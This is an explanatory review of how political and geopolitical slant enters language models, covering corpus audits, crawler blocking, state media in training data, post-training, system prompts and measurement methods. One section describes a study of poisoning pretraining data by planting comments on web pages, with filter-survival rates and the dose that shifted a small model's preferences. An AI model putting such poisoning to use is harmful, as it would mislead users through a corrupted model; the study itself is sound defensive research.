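# Where political and geopolitical bias in large language models comes from: training data, post-training, retrieval and prompts

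## Where a political slant can enter a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all run on such models, and people ask them political questions, such as who started a war, what a party wants, or whether a government is democratic. The answers do not always treat all sides alike. A model may accept an excuse from one army but reject it from another, argue one party's case at length and the other's in three bullet points, or decline to discuss one government's prisoners.

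Finding the cause of such a difference is usually harder than showing that it exists. A chatbot is built and run in many steps, and a slant at almost any of them could produce the same answer. Suppose a chatbot sides with China in a dispute over fishing grounds. Its training text may have favored China, or the people or programs that graded its answers may have scored that position higher. The company running it may have instructed it to take China's side, or a search engine may have returned three articles from Chinese state media.

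Researchers study both political slant, a consistent tendency to favour one side of a domestic political dispute, and geopolitical slant, a consistent tendency to favour or disfavour a state, its government or its leaders. These definitions deliberately leave out the cause, because that is what we want to find out. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) instead defines geopolitical bias as favouring perspectives "based on the dominant narratives embedded in their training data", which treats training data as the cause before this has been tested.

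A finding about political slant may not hold for geopolitical slant. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found a strong correlation between the political stances in open training datasets and the behaviour of models. The correlation was already present in most base models, which have only been trained to predict text. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked models to judge conflicts between states and found six of seven base models close to neutral. Both results could be right, since the studies used different questions and tests.

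### From web crawl to chat window

Most companies publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents how one of the institute's model families was built, from the raw web data to the finished assistant, and the institute released both the data and the checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Commercial models differ in the details, but their training follows broadly the same order.

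The work starts with collecting and filtering text. Olmo 3's developers took 104 dumps of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, containing 252.6 billion documents. Automatic filters removed spam, adult pages, repetitive text and non-English pages, leaving 38.8 billion. The developers then removed duplicates, sorted the remaining 9.7 billion documents into 24 topics, including politics, and scored each page for quality with a small classifier. They used topic and score to decide how much of each kind of page to include. In one example, they dropped the bottom 40% of a topic and repeated the top 5% seven times. Web pages made up 76% of the final mix of nearly six trillion tokens, while Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks made up 0.04%.

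Training data can become politically lopsided without anyone intending it. An English-only filter removes most of what people in China, Iran or Russia write about their own governments, so the descriptions that remain come largely from people writing in English. The data also depends on which sites crawlers can reach. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compares the robots.txt files of news sites, in which site owners list the crawlers they want to keep out. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. The file is only a request, so these figures do not show what any company collected. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *State media control influences large language models* that state-owned outlets have not faced the financial pressure that weakened newspapers in democracies, and often have no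 paywall. State outlets could therefore have a larger share of the training text than they have of readers.

The next stage, pretraining, takes over 90% of the computing in Olmo's case. A model that has been through only this stage is called a base model. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. This procedure does not distinguish true sentences from frequent ones. If "separatist" follows the names of a region's leaders far more often than "independence activist" does, the weights will come to reflect that. They may also reflect it unevenly across languages. Chinese and English text consist of different tokens, so associations from Chinese pages can show up more strongly in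 Chinese answers. A difference in slant when the same model gets the same question in another language is called a prompt-language effect.

A model labelled "base" can already have been trained on example instructions and other models' output. After its main training run, Olmo 3 was trained on a further 100 billion tokens of selected text, which included example instructions and answers as well as reasoning generated by other developers' models, among them Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. A slant in another developer's model could enter a base model this way.

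A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training is all the later training that turns it into an assistant. It typically begins with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict good replies that people or another model wrote for sample requests. If those replies summarise one party's programme and rebut the other's, the model will learn to do the same, just as it learns their polite tone.

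In preference training, developers take pairs of answers to the same request, each pair labelled with the better answer, and train the model to favour the preferred ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this through a reward model, a second model trained to score answers as the judges did, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs directly. Judges who mark down criticism of their own government as rude, but accept the same criticism of a neighbouring government, would teach the model the same double standard. Developers also use this kind of training to shape a model's political behaviour deliberately. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding the company's model for answers that fit written character traits, including that nobody should be able to identify it as conservative or liberal. Anthropic's aim is balance,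 but the technique would also work for other aims.

The refusal policy is the set of rules, trained into the model or added around it, that determines which requests the model declines. A rule can cover protests in one country but not in another. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe Chinese regulations from 2023 that forbid generated content "harming the nation's image".

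The remaining steps do not change the model's weights. An operator, usually the company offering the chatbot, writes instructions, called a system prompt, that the model processes before the user's message. The operator might instruct the model to use one state's name for a disputed island. According to Anthropic, its system prompt can make a "substantial difference" to political answers. Waight and colleagues describe a cruder case, in which Elon Musk's company xAI acknowledged that a change to the response software for its chatbot Grok had steered the chatbot towards one political topic.

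Many chatbots retrieve documents, usually web pages, and place them in the prompt before the model answers. If most of the pages retrieved about a border clash come from one side's press, the answer may favor that side even when the model itself does not. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) leaves web search out of its evaluation because retrieval and source selection are separate systems. That is reasonable for testing the model on its own, but a good score then covers only part of what users see.

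The user's own prompt is the last place a slant can enter. OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions on 100 American topics, wording each topic five ways, from charged liberal to charged conservative. The models stayed near-objective when the wording was neutral and showed moderate bias when it was emotionally charged, with charged liberal questions having the strongest effect. Two people who ask the same model about the same border policy may therefore get answers with different slants if their questions differ in emotional tone.

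### When unequal treatment is a slant

Because only some states invade their neighbours, a model that described all states in the same terms would be wrong. The same applies to parties and politicians. Unequal treatment therefore isn't an error in itself, and a test for slant has to distinguish favouritism from accurate descriptions of real differences.

One way to test a model for geopolitical bias is to keep the facts of a story fixed and swap the countries' names. In one of Bladon and Bent's stories, a military aircraft from country A enters the airspace of country B, which shoots it down and kills the crew. A claims a navigation error, while B says the incursion was deliberate. The model has to choose which country acted more justifiably, first with France as A and China as B, then the other way round. Only the names change, so a consistent lean towards one country has to come from its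 name. Bladon and Bent also asked which country acted *less* justifiably, since a real preference should reverse the answer. They based their main results on the 31 of 79 stories where the answer mostly reversed.

A swap test shows that changing a country's name changes the model's judgment, but not whether the name should matter. If one air force has a long record of incursions, its claim of navigation error is less credible, and a well-informed human judge might fail the test for that reason. Bladon and Bent partly avoid this problem by using invented countries. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest, while the French model Mistral rated Bretherland highest. Invented countries have no track record that could explain these ratings, though the sound of their names still carries associations with real places.

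Tests of accuracy compare a model's answer with a known record. Pan and Xu, for instance, require a correct answer about Gao Yu to state that she is a journalist who was arrested. A model can pass such a test and still be slanted if every sentence is true but it adds caveats to only one side. It can also fail without being slanted if it is equally wrong about everyone.

Salnikov and colleagues gave models two national accounts of a real historical event and asked which was correct. A model that picks the American account may favour America, or that account may be better supported, and the choice alone does not show which. The researchers therefore also labelled each account with its country, and then swapped the labels. With the correct labels, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini called both accounts wrong in 7.1% of its answers on disputes between the United States and China. With the labels swapped, it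 did so in 42.9%. The model was reacting to whether the label matched the content, not to either one alone.

Researchers and AI developers disagree about what political bias is. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inconsistency. By this standard, someone who hates cats has no special bias against them if he dislikes all animals equally. OpenAI counts five things as bias, including one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals and any political opinion that the model presents as its own. A model that expressed firm political views but treated all sides the same way would do well on the consistency standard and badly on OpenAI's. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition.

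Phan and colleagues point out that a model can be consistent by hedging every political answer. It then looks balanced on a measure of tone, even though it helps neither side. They added a separate helpfulness score to catch this. Their pairs (Obama and Reagan, socialism and capitalism) also differ in more than political side, so two good answers about them can be expected to differ somewhat.

### Three measures

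A forced-choice question makes a model pick between two options, A and B. Researchers with access to the model's probabilities can skip generating an answer and use the probability of each letter as the next token to calculate the log-odds, the natural logarithm of P(A)/P(B). A value of zero means the two options are equally likely, +1 means A is about 2.7 times as likely as B, and +3 means A is about 20 times as likely.

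Models tend to favour whichever option stands first (or second), so one asks in both orders and averages. Suppose a model picks country X with probability 0.7 when the question names X first, and 0.5 when it names X second:

- X first: ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85
- X second: ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0
- average: 0.42, which is about 1.5 to 1 for X

Half the *difference* between the two readings is also 0.42, which is the effect of coming first. In this example, that effect happens to be as strong as the preference for X. The two add up when X comes first and cancel when it comes second. Someone who had asked only with X first would have reported odds of 2.3 to 1.

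Log-odds give a lot of weight to near-certainty. If the 0.7 were 0.99, the average log-odds would be 2.3, or 10 to 1, although the plain average of the two probabilities corresponds to only about 3 to 1. A user who always gets the model's most likely answer would see no difference between 0.7 and 0.99. The measure is also unreliable when a model puts hardly any probability on A or B, which is a particular problem with base models.

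Free-text answers need another measure, such as how often judges find one answer in a pair more favourable than the other. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English and translated the answers into one language. Nine research assistants then chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government, without knowing which prompt language had produced it. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance, so the judges were not just responding to some general feature of the Chinese answers. The measure doesn't capture the size of the differences, so 75% could reflect many small ones or fewer large ones. It also compares the answers only with each other, so it can't show whether the Chinese answers are too favourable to Beijing, the English ones are too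 harsh, or both.

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and it depends on what counts as declining. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to each model in 100 separate conversations. They identified refusals using stock phrases that annotators had picked out from non-answers, together with a limit of 100 characters. This method can miss a long, polite evasion, which is one reason they also measured length and accuracy. The overall refusal rate is also a poor measure of slant. Anthropic measured a 9% refusal rate for Meta's Llama 4 on paired political requests, and that figure would be the same whether the refusals were split evenly between the two sides or all fell on one.

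### Telling the sources apart

To trace a slant to its source, researchers change one step and keep the others fixed. They expect a different result for each possible source.

| If the slant comes from | one would expect it to | so compare |
|---|---|---|
| the training text | appear in the base model already, and vary with the language of the prompt | the base model with an even split; the same question in two languages |
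| post-training | appear between base model and chat model, and perhaps follow the maker's country | both versions of one model; models from different countries |
| a refusal policy | stop and start sharply at the edge of a topic | refusal rates on sensitive and less sensitive questions |
| retrieval | vanish when search is off | the same question with and without search |
| a system prompt | change while the weights stay fixed | one model under different instructions |

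All of these signs can mislead. Social stereotypes do follow the pattern expected if bias comes from the training text. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed several models through more than 780 checkpoints and found that in the smallest OLMo 2 model, bias rose most steeply within the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards. But this result concerns stereotypes about gender or profession, not views about states, and a base model that looks neutral on states may have a preference that the test fails to bring out. An apparent slant in a base model may also come from chat examples mixed into its training text. Bladon and Bent suspected that this had happened with the Chinese model GLM 4, one of the seven they studied, and set it aside.

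A difference between a model's answers in two languages is also an unreliable sign of the training text's influence. Waight and colleagues note that companies could erase the difference by translating prompts behind the scenes or by extensive fine-tuning, and the text's influence would remain. Conversely, if a company did most of its post-training in English, the model might be less even-handed in Chinese, and that would look like an effect of the Chinese web.

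A model's measured slant can change sharply after post-training. Bladon and Bent measured Qwen 2.5 at −0.15 log-odds towards China as a base model and +2.91 as a chat model. However, they say they cannot tell whether post-training installs a preference or makes an existing one visible to the test. A maker effect, a difference in slant that follows the country or company behind the model, does not identify the source either. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's region of origin affects its training data, its languages and its moderation rules all at once.

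Public checkpoints make it possible to locate more precisely the training stage at which a preference appears. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traces a non-political preference, for harmless options, through the training of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct. The preference did not change from the base model through fine-tuning on examples, then jumped at direct preference optimization (DPO). The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through the same stages without the jump. Its preference pairs were ranked by the quality of reasoning rather than the conduct of an assistant, so the content of the pairs probably matters more than the stage itself.

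Either a rule or a gap in the training text can make a model's answers change sharply from one topic to another. Pan and Xu observe that decades of censorship have removed much writing about protests from the Chinese web. That may be why a model has little to say about a particular event. With search turned off, the model relies on older knowledge and may also write a shorter, vaguer answer that shows less of any slant. With search on, the model's own slant can affect which of ten retrieved pages shapes the reply.

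A system prompt can change a model's political slant without changing its weights. GPT-4o-mini chose the American account in 81.0% of its answers on disputes between the United States and China. When Salnikov and colleagues told it to answer as a Chinese patriot, that share fell to 4.8%. The drop shows how steerable the model is, but not why it favored the American account without that instruction. Unknown or unequal system prompts also make it harder to compare different companies' models. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini without any, so the differences between their scores combine the effects of the weights and the instructions.

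## What the training data contain

If a slant comes from the training text, it should be detectable there. Researchers can study only the few open corpora (collections of training text) and hope that the closed ones are similar. They may well be, because nearly every developer starts from the same archive, Common Crawl. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), refined Common Crawl text makes up over 80% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama.

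### Counting left and right

In the latest version of their paper, Ceron and colleagues counted political documents in the training data of three model families: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 (from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) and Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI). They examined six datasets. Four are for pretraining: Dolma 3 and the more selective Dolmino 3 for Olmo, RefinedWeb for Falcon, and the Pile for Pythia. The other two contain Olmo's post-training data, one with example answers for fine-tuning and one with preference pairs.

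The training data contain trillions of words, too many for anyone to read, so the researchers drew random samples and had language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Sampling error is a minor concern. In an earlier version of the paper, based on Olmo 2, the models classified 4.1% of a 100,000-document sample from one corpus as left-leaning and 1.5% as right-leaning. In a sample of 200,000, the shares were 4.3% and 1.6%.

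The sorting is a bigger worry. Two models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, labelled the documents. If one called a document political and the other called it neutral, the political label was kept. If they disagreed about the direction, Gemma's label was used. In a test on American news articles that human annotators had already rated, Qwen recognised 51% of the left-leaning articles and 73% of the right-leaning ones, while Gemma recognised 50% and 68%. When either model called an article left or right, it agreed with the annotators more than 80% of the time.

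These errors bias the results against the paper's main finding. The test set contained 1.8 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one, but Qwen's labels would have given a ratio of about 1.2, and Gemma's about 1.4. On news, at least, both models understate how left-leaning a collection is.

Blogs and forum posts may be different. The instructions to the models also list "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one. This is questionable because "estate tax" is the tax's legal name in the United States, so an accountant's factual web page could be rated slightly left-leaning for using it.

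About 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, compared with 2.5% of the post-training documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by 1.66 to 2.55 times in the pretraining corpora and by 6.28 and 4.46 times in the two post-training datasets. In a sample of 30,000 neutral documents, the largest topics included casual conversation, Python code, arithmetic and cancer research.

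Because so few of the documents are political, even a low rate of false positives could account for much of the total. Qwen labelled about 10% of the neutral news articles as left or right. If it mislabelled all neutral web pages at that rate, the false positives alone would exceed the 5.4% of documents that the two models labelled as political. The models must therefore mislabel pages such as recipes far less often than neutral news articles, but it is uncertain how many of the 5.4% are really political.

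The high ratios in the post-training data may come partly from safety examples, in which an assistant declines an offensive request, such as one for a racist joke, and explains why. Some of the largest topics in the fine-tuning data have typical words such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respectful", and look like such examples. If the classifiers count these refusals as left-leaning, a ratio of six to one may reflect them more than it reflects views on taxes or immigration.

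As a second check, the researchers labelled 94 popular American news outlets by the slant of their articles, then matched the outlets to the web addresses of documents in the corpora. Left-leaning outlets supplied 85.9% of the matched documents in RefinedWeb, 84.6% in Dolma 3 and 79.9% in Dolmino 3.

This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets, or 79%, were labeled left-leaning. The earlier version of the paper corrected for this by giving each side's outlets the same total weight. Applying the same correction to the new figures gives left-leaning shares of about 62%, 60% and 52%, so the imbalance nearly disappears in Dolmino 3, which has the lowest share. Whether to correct at all is debatable, because if Americans visit more left-leaning outlets, the list reflects the news market accurately, and a corpus that copies the market will lean left too.

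A second group studied another corpus and reached a partly different result. In *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), Jaebeom You and colleagues examined 15 contested topics in C4, a cleaned extract of Common Crawl used to train older Google models such as T5 and PaLM. They used language models playing several personas to do the labelling. They found that the corpus leaned clearly progressive on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but was fairly balanced on economic topics. Ceron and colleagues, by contrast, counted nearly three times as many documents against free-market policies as in favour of them in both RefinedWeb and the Pile. The choice of topics, the labelling method or the corpora themselves could explain the disagreement. The evidence for a leftward lean is therefore stronger on social questions than on economic ones.

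### How a few kinds of source come to dominate

Left- and right-leaning documents come from different kinds of site. The detailed figures are in the earlier version of the paper by Ceron and colleagues, so they describe Olmo 2's corpora, not Olmo 3's. They cover the 25 largest source domains:

| Share of documents from | Dolma, left-leaning | Dolma, right-leaning | Dolmino, left-leaning | Dolmino, right-leaning |
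|---|---|---|---|---|
| blogs | 12% | 17% | 7% | 21% |
| highly ranked news outlets | 11% | 7% | 14% | 1% |

*The Guardian* and HuffPost were the main sources of left-leaning text, with smaller contributions from *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. The discussion site FreeRepublic and the opinion site Townhall supplied more right-leaning text than *National Review* and *The Telegraph*. In Dolmino, the more selective corpus, two fundamentalist Christian sites, the Institute for Creation Research and Conservapedia, were more prominent than Townhall.

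A model trained on this data would learn the left's case mostly from edited journalism and the right's case more often from blog posts. This difference could affect the model's bias as much as the ratio of left-wing to right-wing text. A model that learns to write like a reputable newspaper might also pick up the newspaper's assumptions, although none of these studies tests this.

A source must meet several conditions to get into a corpus, and the first is that a crawler can reach it. Common Crawl can't fetch pages behind a login, which excludes much of social media. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists Blogspot, Wikipedia, eBay and europa.eu, the website of the European Union's institutions, among Common Crawl's most frequent domains in December 2025. An institution that publishes a lot of free text on open pages will be well represented even if few people read it.

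Politically neutral and factually reliable news outlets also bar AI crawlers far more often than other outlets do. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets by slant and accuracy. They found that 58.0% of politically neutral outlets barred OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Among outlets with high factual reporting, 55.4% barred it, compared with 3.7% of those with low factual reporting. *Is Misinformation More Open?* found a similar gap, and also reported that reputable news sites name an average of 15.5 AI crawlers in their robots.txt files, while misinformation sites name 0.77.

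Based on these figures, blocking should make the news in new corpora less accurate and more partisan. It may also shift the news to the right, since left-leaning outlets block almost five times as often as right-leaning ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report similar changes in FineWeb, a widely used English extract of Common Crawl. The share of text from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025, while the share from what they call hyperpartisan domains grew from 27.7% to 31.0%. They don't claim that blocking caused either change.

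The word "hyperpartisan" is also misleading here, because it describes a site's audience, based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared its links on Twitter. The word pairs most typical of the left-hand group include "Student, Yale" and "Grants, NIH" (the American government's medical research agency). Some of the growth may therefore come from universities and research institutions whose links Democrats share, rather than from angry political sites.

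Blocking also works slowly, because older copies remain, and a developer who uses old crawls still gets the newspaper articles in them. FineWeb-Edu is an educational selection from FineWeb. More than 20% of the text it had gathered before 2024 came from domains that by August 2025 barred Common Crawl from those same pages.

*The Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *Bild* and *Le Monde* allow OpenAI's crawlers but block those of other companies, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. Two chatbots may therefore have been trained on different newspapers for purely commercial reasons, and an audit of open corpora would miss this difference.

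Developers who want to avoid copyright trouble end up with an odder selection of news sources. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus made only of public-domain and openly licensed text. Its 20 news sources include Meduza, a Russian outlet in exile; Agenzia Fides, a Vatican news agency; and Tasnim, an Iranian agency close to the Revolutionary Guards. The corpus includes these outlets because they chose a Creative Commons licence, not to balance one another.

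Developers then filter the crawled text for quality. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model graded half a million snippets for educational value, and a simpler model then extended the grades to hundreds of millions more. Such scores probably favour text that reads like a textbook, an encyclopedia or an agency report, whatever its politics. The table above is consistent with this: between Dolma and the more selective Dolmino, established news outlets became more common on the left and almost disappeared on the right. But the two corpora also draw on different collections, so filtering may not fully explain the change.

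How developers remove duplicates also affects the balance of the data. FineWeb's developers removed repeated pages within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online for years can appear many times. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, or 58 million without the repeats.

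### Countries and languages

About half of the million most visited websites are mainly in English, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, with Japanese and Spanish next at around 6% each. (Their list undercounts Chinese sites because it relies on Google's Chrome browser, which few people in China use.) The gap between English and some other languages is much wider. Tens of millions of people speak Javanese, but mC4, the multilingual version of C4, contains 600,000 tokens of it against 2.7 trillion tokens of English, according to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). The review also describes the English C4 as heavy in Wikipedia articles, patents and American news.

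It is harder to find out which countries a corpus is about. The closest recent measurements concern image captions, which are a kind of web text but not the main training data for language models. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) matched captions to countries and found that the United States ranked first in all four collections it examined, with 14% to 21% of the captions it could match to a country. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that English captions mention the United States, Britain and Canada too often and African and South American countries too rarely. In Japanese captions, Japan came first. If ordinary web text follows the same pattern, an English-only filter affects how much of the training text is about each country, as well as whose descriptions it contains.

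The audit by Li and colleagues is the most useful for geopolitical slant. They searched FineWeb's crawls from 2013 to 2025 for the web addresses of state media outlets, using a list that rates how far the government controls each outlet. State media here includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, which are categorized separately from controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. In the English crawls, the controlled outlets' share of all state media pages rose from 39% to 93%.

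State media as a whole shrank from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%. The figures imply that controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% of all pages to about 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to just over 0.01%. Controlled pages more than doubled around 2016, but the sharp jump in their share of state media after mid-2024 happened because independent broadcasters blocked the crawlers and most controlled outlets did not.

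The labels also account for a little of the rise. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 the agency that runs Voice of America moved from the independent to the controlled category. With the 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33% to 82%. The United States supplied the most English state media pages (15.7 million), followed by Russia (8.3 million), and China came tenth (2.4 million).

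Even a fraction of a percent may matter, since most web pages don't discuss Crimea or Taiwan. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the share among news pages would be more informative, but they did not calculate it.

State media supply a much larger share of the text in some smaller languages. In FineWeb-2, they account for 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages, compared with 1.0% of Russian pages and 0.2% of Chinese pages. (Waight and colleagues also found Chinese state media in CulturaX, another multilingual corpus.) A high share does not always mean that one government dominates. Roughly 40% of the Belarusian state media pages come from independent outlets, and since the audit lists no such outlets in Belarus, foreign broadcasters must have published them. A model may therefore learn Belarusian partly from the Belarusian government's press and partly from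 foreign broadcasters that disagree with it. For Norwegian Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, the share is 7.7%, all of it from independent broadcasters.

### Text planted in comment sections

The cases so far involve text that publishers chose to put on their pages, but many pages also carry comments from strangers. Governments and political parties have long used fake commenters to influence human readers. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether text planted this way would get through crawling and filtering into a training corpus.

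They posted nothing on real websites. Instead, they took stored pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the filters that Olmo 3's developers have published. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. The planted text survived extraction from the page's code in 71.9% of those cases, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters. Multiplied together, this gives a chance of about 0.13% that text aimed at a random web page reaches the corpus. (The paper's introduction rounds the estimate to 0.15%.)

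For comparison, Graf and colleagues note that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus. The comparison is a little unfair, because a planted comment is a few dozen words on somebody else's page, whereas a Wikipedia article is a whole document. The estimate also depends on one developer's filters, but those filters did little to single out planted text. Pages with ordinary comments got through at a rate of 7.2%, not much more often than pages with planted ones.

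The researchers then trained small models on text that included planted content praising one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this content made up one token in a thousand, their largest base model favored the praised company in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without it. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples reduced the difference from 19 percentage points to 2.6.

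None of this was political, and the largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. People also argue about Crimea far more than about Airbus, so a planted political claim would have to compete with a large amount of genuine text. Comment campaigns aimed at human readers could still unintentionally leave traces in training data. Counts based on web addresses would miss them, because a comment praising a government under an article in *The Guardian* is counted as text from *The Guardian*.

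### Comparing the data with the models

A lean in the data matters here only if models share it. To compare the two, Ceron and colleagues scored both on eight policy issues, including environmental protection, immigration and the welfare state. A dataset's score is the number of supporting documents minus opposing ones, divided by the total of both. The Pile, for instance, has 1,061 documents in favour of more environmental protection and 313 against, which gives (1,061 − 313) / 1,374 = 0.54.

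To score the models, they used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. They put each statement to a model in many wordings, counted how often it agreed and disagreed, and gave more weight to statements on which its answers were consistent. The average correlation between model and dataset scores was 0.88, out of a maximum of 1. For Pythia, the correlation was not statistically significant.

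A correlation of 0.88 is very high for social science, but each correlation was calculated from only eight data points. With that few points, the usual 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.88 runs from about 0.46 to 0.98.

The choice of issues is a more serious problem. Support is the left-wing position on four of the eight issues, and opposition is on the other four, so anything that leans left will tend to score high on the first four and low on the rest. A model that took the left-wing side equally strongly on every issue, regardless of what any corpus contained, would have a correlation of 0.90 with the Pile, based on the document counts in the paper's appendix. The test can therefore confirm that both the data and the models lean left, but it provides little evidence of whether the models follow the data issue by issue.

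The comparison also can't distinguish one corpus from another. The four pretraining corpora have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model will match a corpus it was never trained on about as well as its own.

The scores for the documents also depend on the language model used to classify them. The earlier version of the paper found that the pretraining corpora contained more opposition than support for an open foreign policy, the issue closest to geopolitics and the only one on which the corpora and the base models disagreed. The researchers suggested that the disagreement arose because the test statements were mostly about the European Union, while the documents were about Guantánamo, Russia and American trade. The latest version, with newer classifiers, reports more support than opposition in all four corpora. If changing the classifier can reverse the result on one issue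 out of eight, the second decimal of the correlation means very little.

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, but with narrower questions, which helps with some of these problems. They used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as lethal injection and pandemic limits on religious gatherings. For each case, they searched five open corpora for relevant documents and had Meta's Llama 3 rate how much each document supported the court's decision. They then asked eight chat models for their own view, 30 times per case.

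Two versions of the first OLMo model had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, the corpus they were trained on. These are lower than 0.88 but are firmer evidence because they rest on 32 data points. Even so, the interval around 0.63 is wide, from roughly 0.36 to 0.80. The study also considered a rival explanation by comparing the models with survey answers to the same questions from at least 1,500 Americans per case. Most models matched the corpora better than they matched the public, Democrats or Republicans. However, the larger Llama 3 model had a correlation of 0.53 with a corpus similar to its training data and 0.48 with Democrats, a difference too small to be meaningful.

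The corpora were again hard to tell apart. Six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma and two other corpora, whether or not they had trained on them. One of the six was OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data are secret. Perhaps OpenAI's data resemble the open corpora, or perhaps something else, such as similar post-training, gives all these models similar opinions. Xu and colleagues found no significant link with post-training data, whereas Ceron and colleagues report high correlations with those data too. These correlations can't show at which stage of training the opinions first arise. That requires comparing the same model before and after post-training.

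### From counting documents to explaining a slant

The open corpora lean left by document count. This result holds across two different methods and corpora from several developers, so training text remains a good candidate explanation for political slant in English. If the corpora had leaned right, it would be hard to blame them for models that lean left.

The size of the lean depends on what counts as balanced, and none of these studies has a standard for that. Balance could mean equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents, or it could mean matching the split among American voters. But a corpus of English text also includes writing by Britons, Indians and Nigerians, whose parties don't correspond to the Democrats and Republicans in the classifiers' instructions.

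Counting documents also gives each one equal weight, although some make up more of the training than others. A book contributes far more tokens than a blog post, and Olmo 3's developers repeated their highest-rated pages. It is also unclear whether a model gets its political views from political documents. The roughly 95% of pretraining text classified as neutral includes scientific articles and government statistics, and a model could learn to favour cutting emissions from a factual description of the greenhouse effect.

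There is even less evidence on geopolitical slant. Li and colleagues counted documents by publisher, so a football report from a Russian state agency counts the same as an editorial on Crimea. None of these audits measured how many documents in a corpus are positive or negative about China, Russia or the United States. Bladon and Bent reported that most base models are close to neutral between states, but there is no corpus figure to compare with that result.

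## Six linked studies that trace state media into chatbot answers

An audit of training text can show how many of a government's documents it contains, but not whether they change a model's answers. Waight and colleagues tried to connect the documents to the answers in six linked studies, published in *Nature* in May 2026. Five trace how news scripted or selected by the Chinese state moves from the web into a training corpus and then into commercial chatbots' answers. The sixth compares 37 other countries. The researchers concede that no single study is decisive and that each result could have a more benign explanation, but they argue that state control of the media best explains all six results together.

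The researchers call the Chinese material state-coordinated media, and avoid the word "propaganda" because people also use it to discredit media they dislike. Most of it is 530,694 articles that Chinese newspapers, both party-run and commercial, printed between 2012 and 2022, apparently from scripts the central government told them to use. An earlier study by some of the same researchers predicted which of about ten million articles came from such scripts, so some of the labels are probably wrong. The other 198,872 articles come from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. Alibaba reportedly developed it with the Communist Party's Publicity Department.

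### Official wording in an open corpus

In Study 1, the researchers looked for this material in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl. Its Chinese part has about 189 million documents. They listed every run of five consecutive words in each document and scored the overlap between lists from 0 to 1. Two documents with a hundred different runs each would score 0.2 if they shared twenty. They counted any pair scoring at least 0.2 as a match. To check this cut-off, two research assistants read a sample of pairs. Even among the weakest matches, which scored from 0.2 to 0.3, one assistant judged 85.6% of the pairs to involve copying and the other 94.8%.

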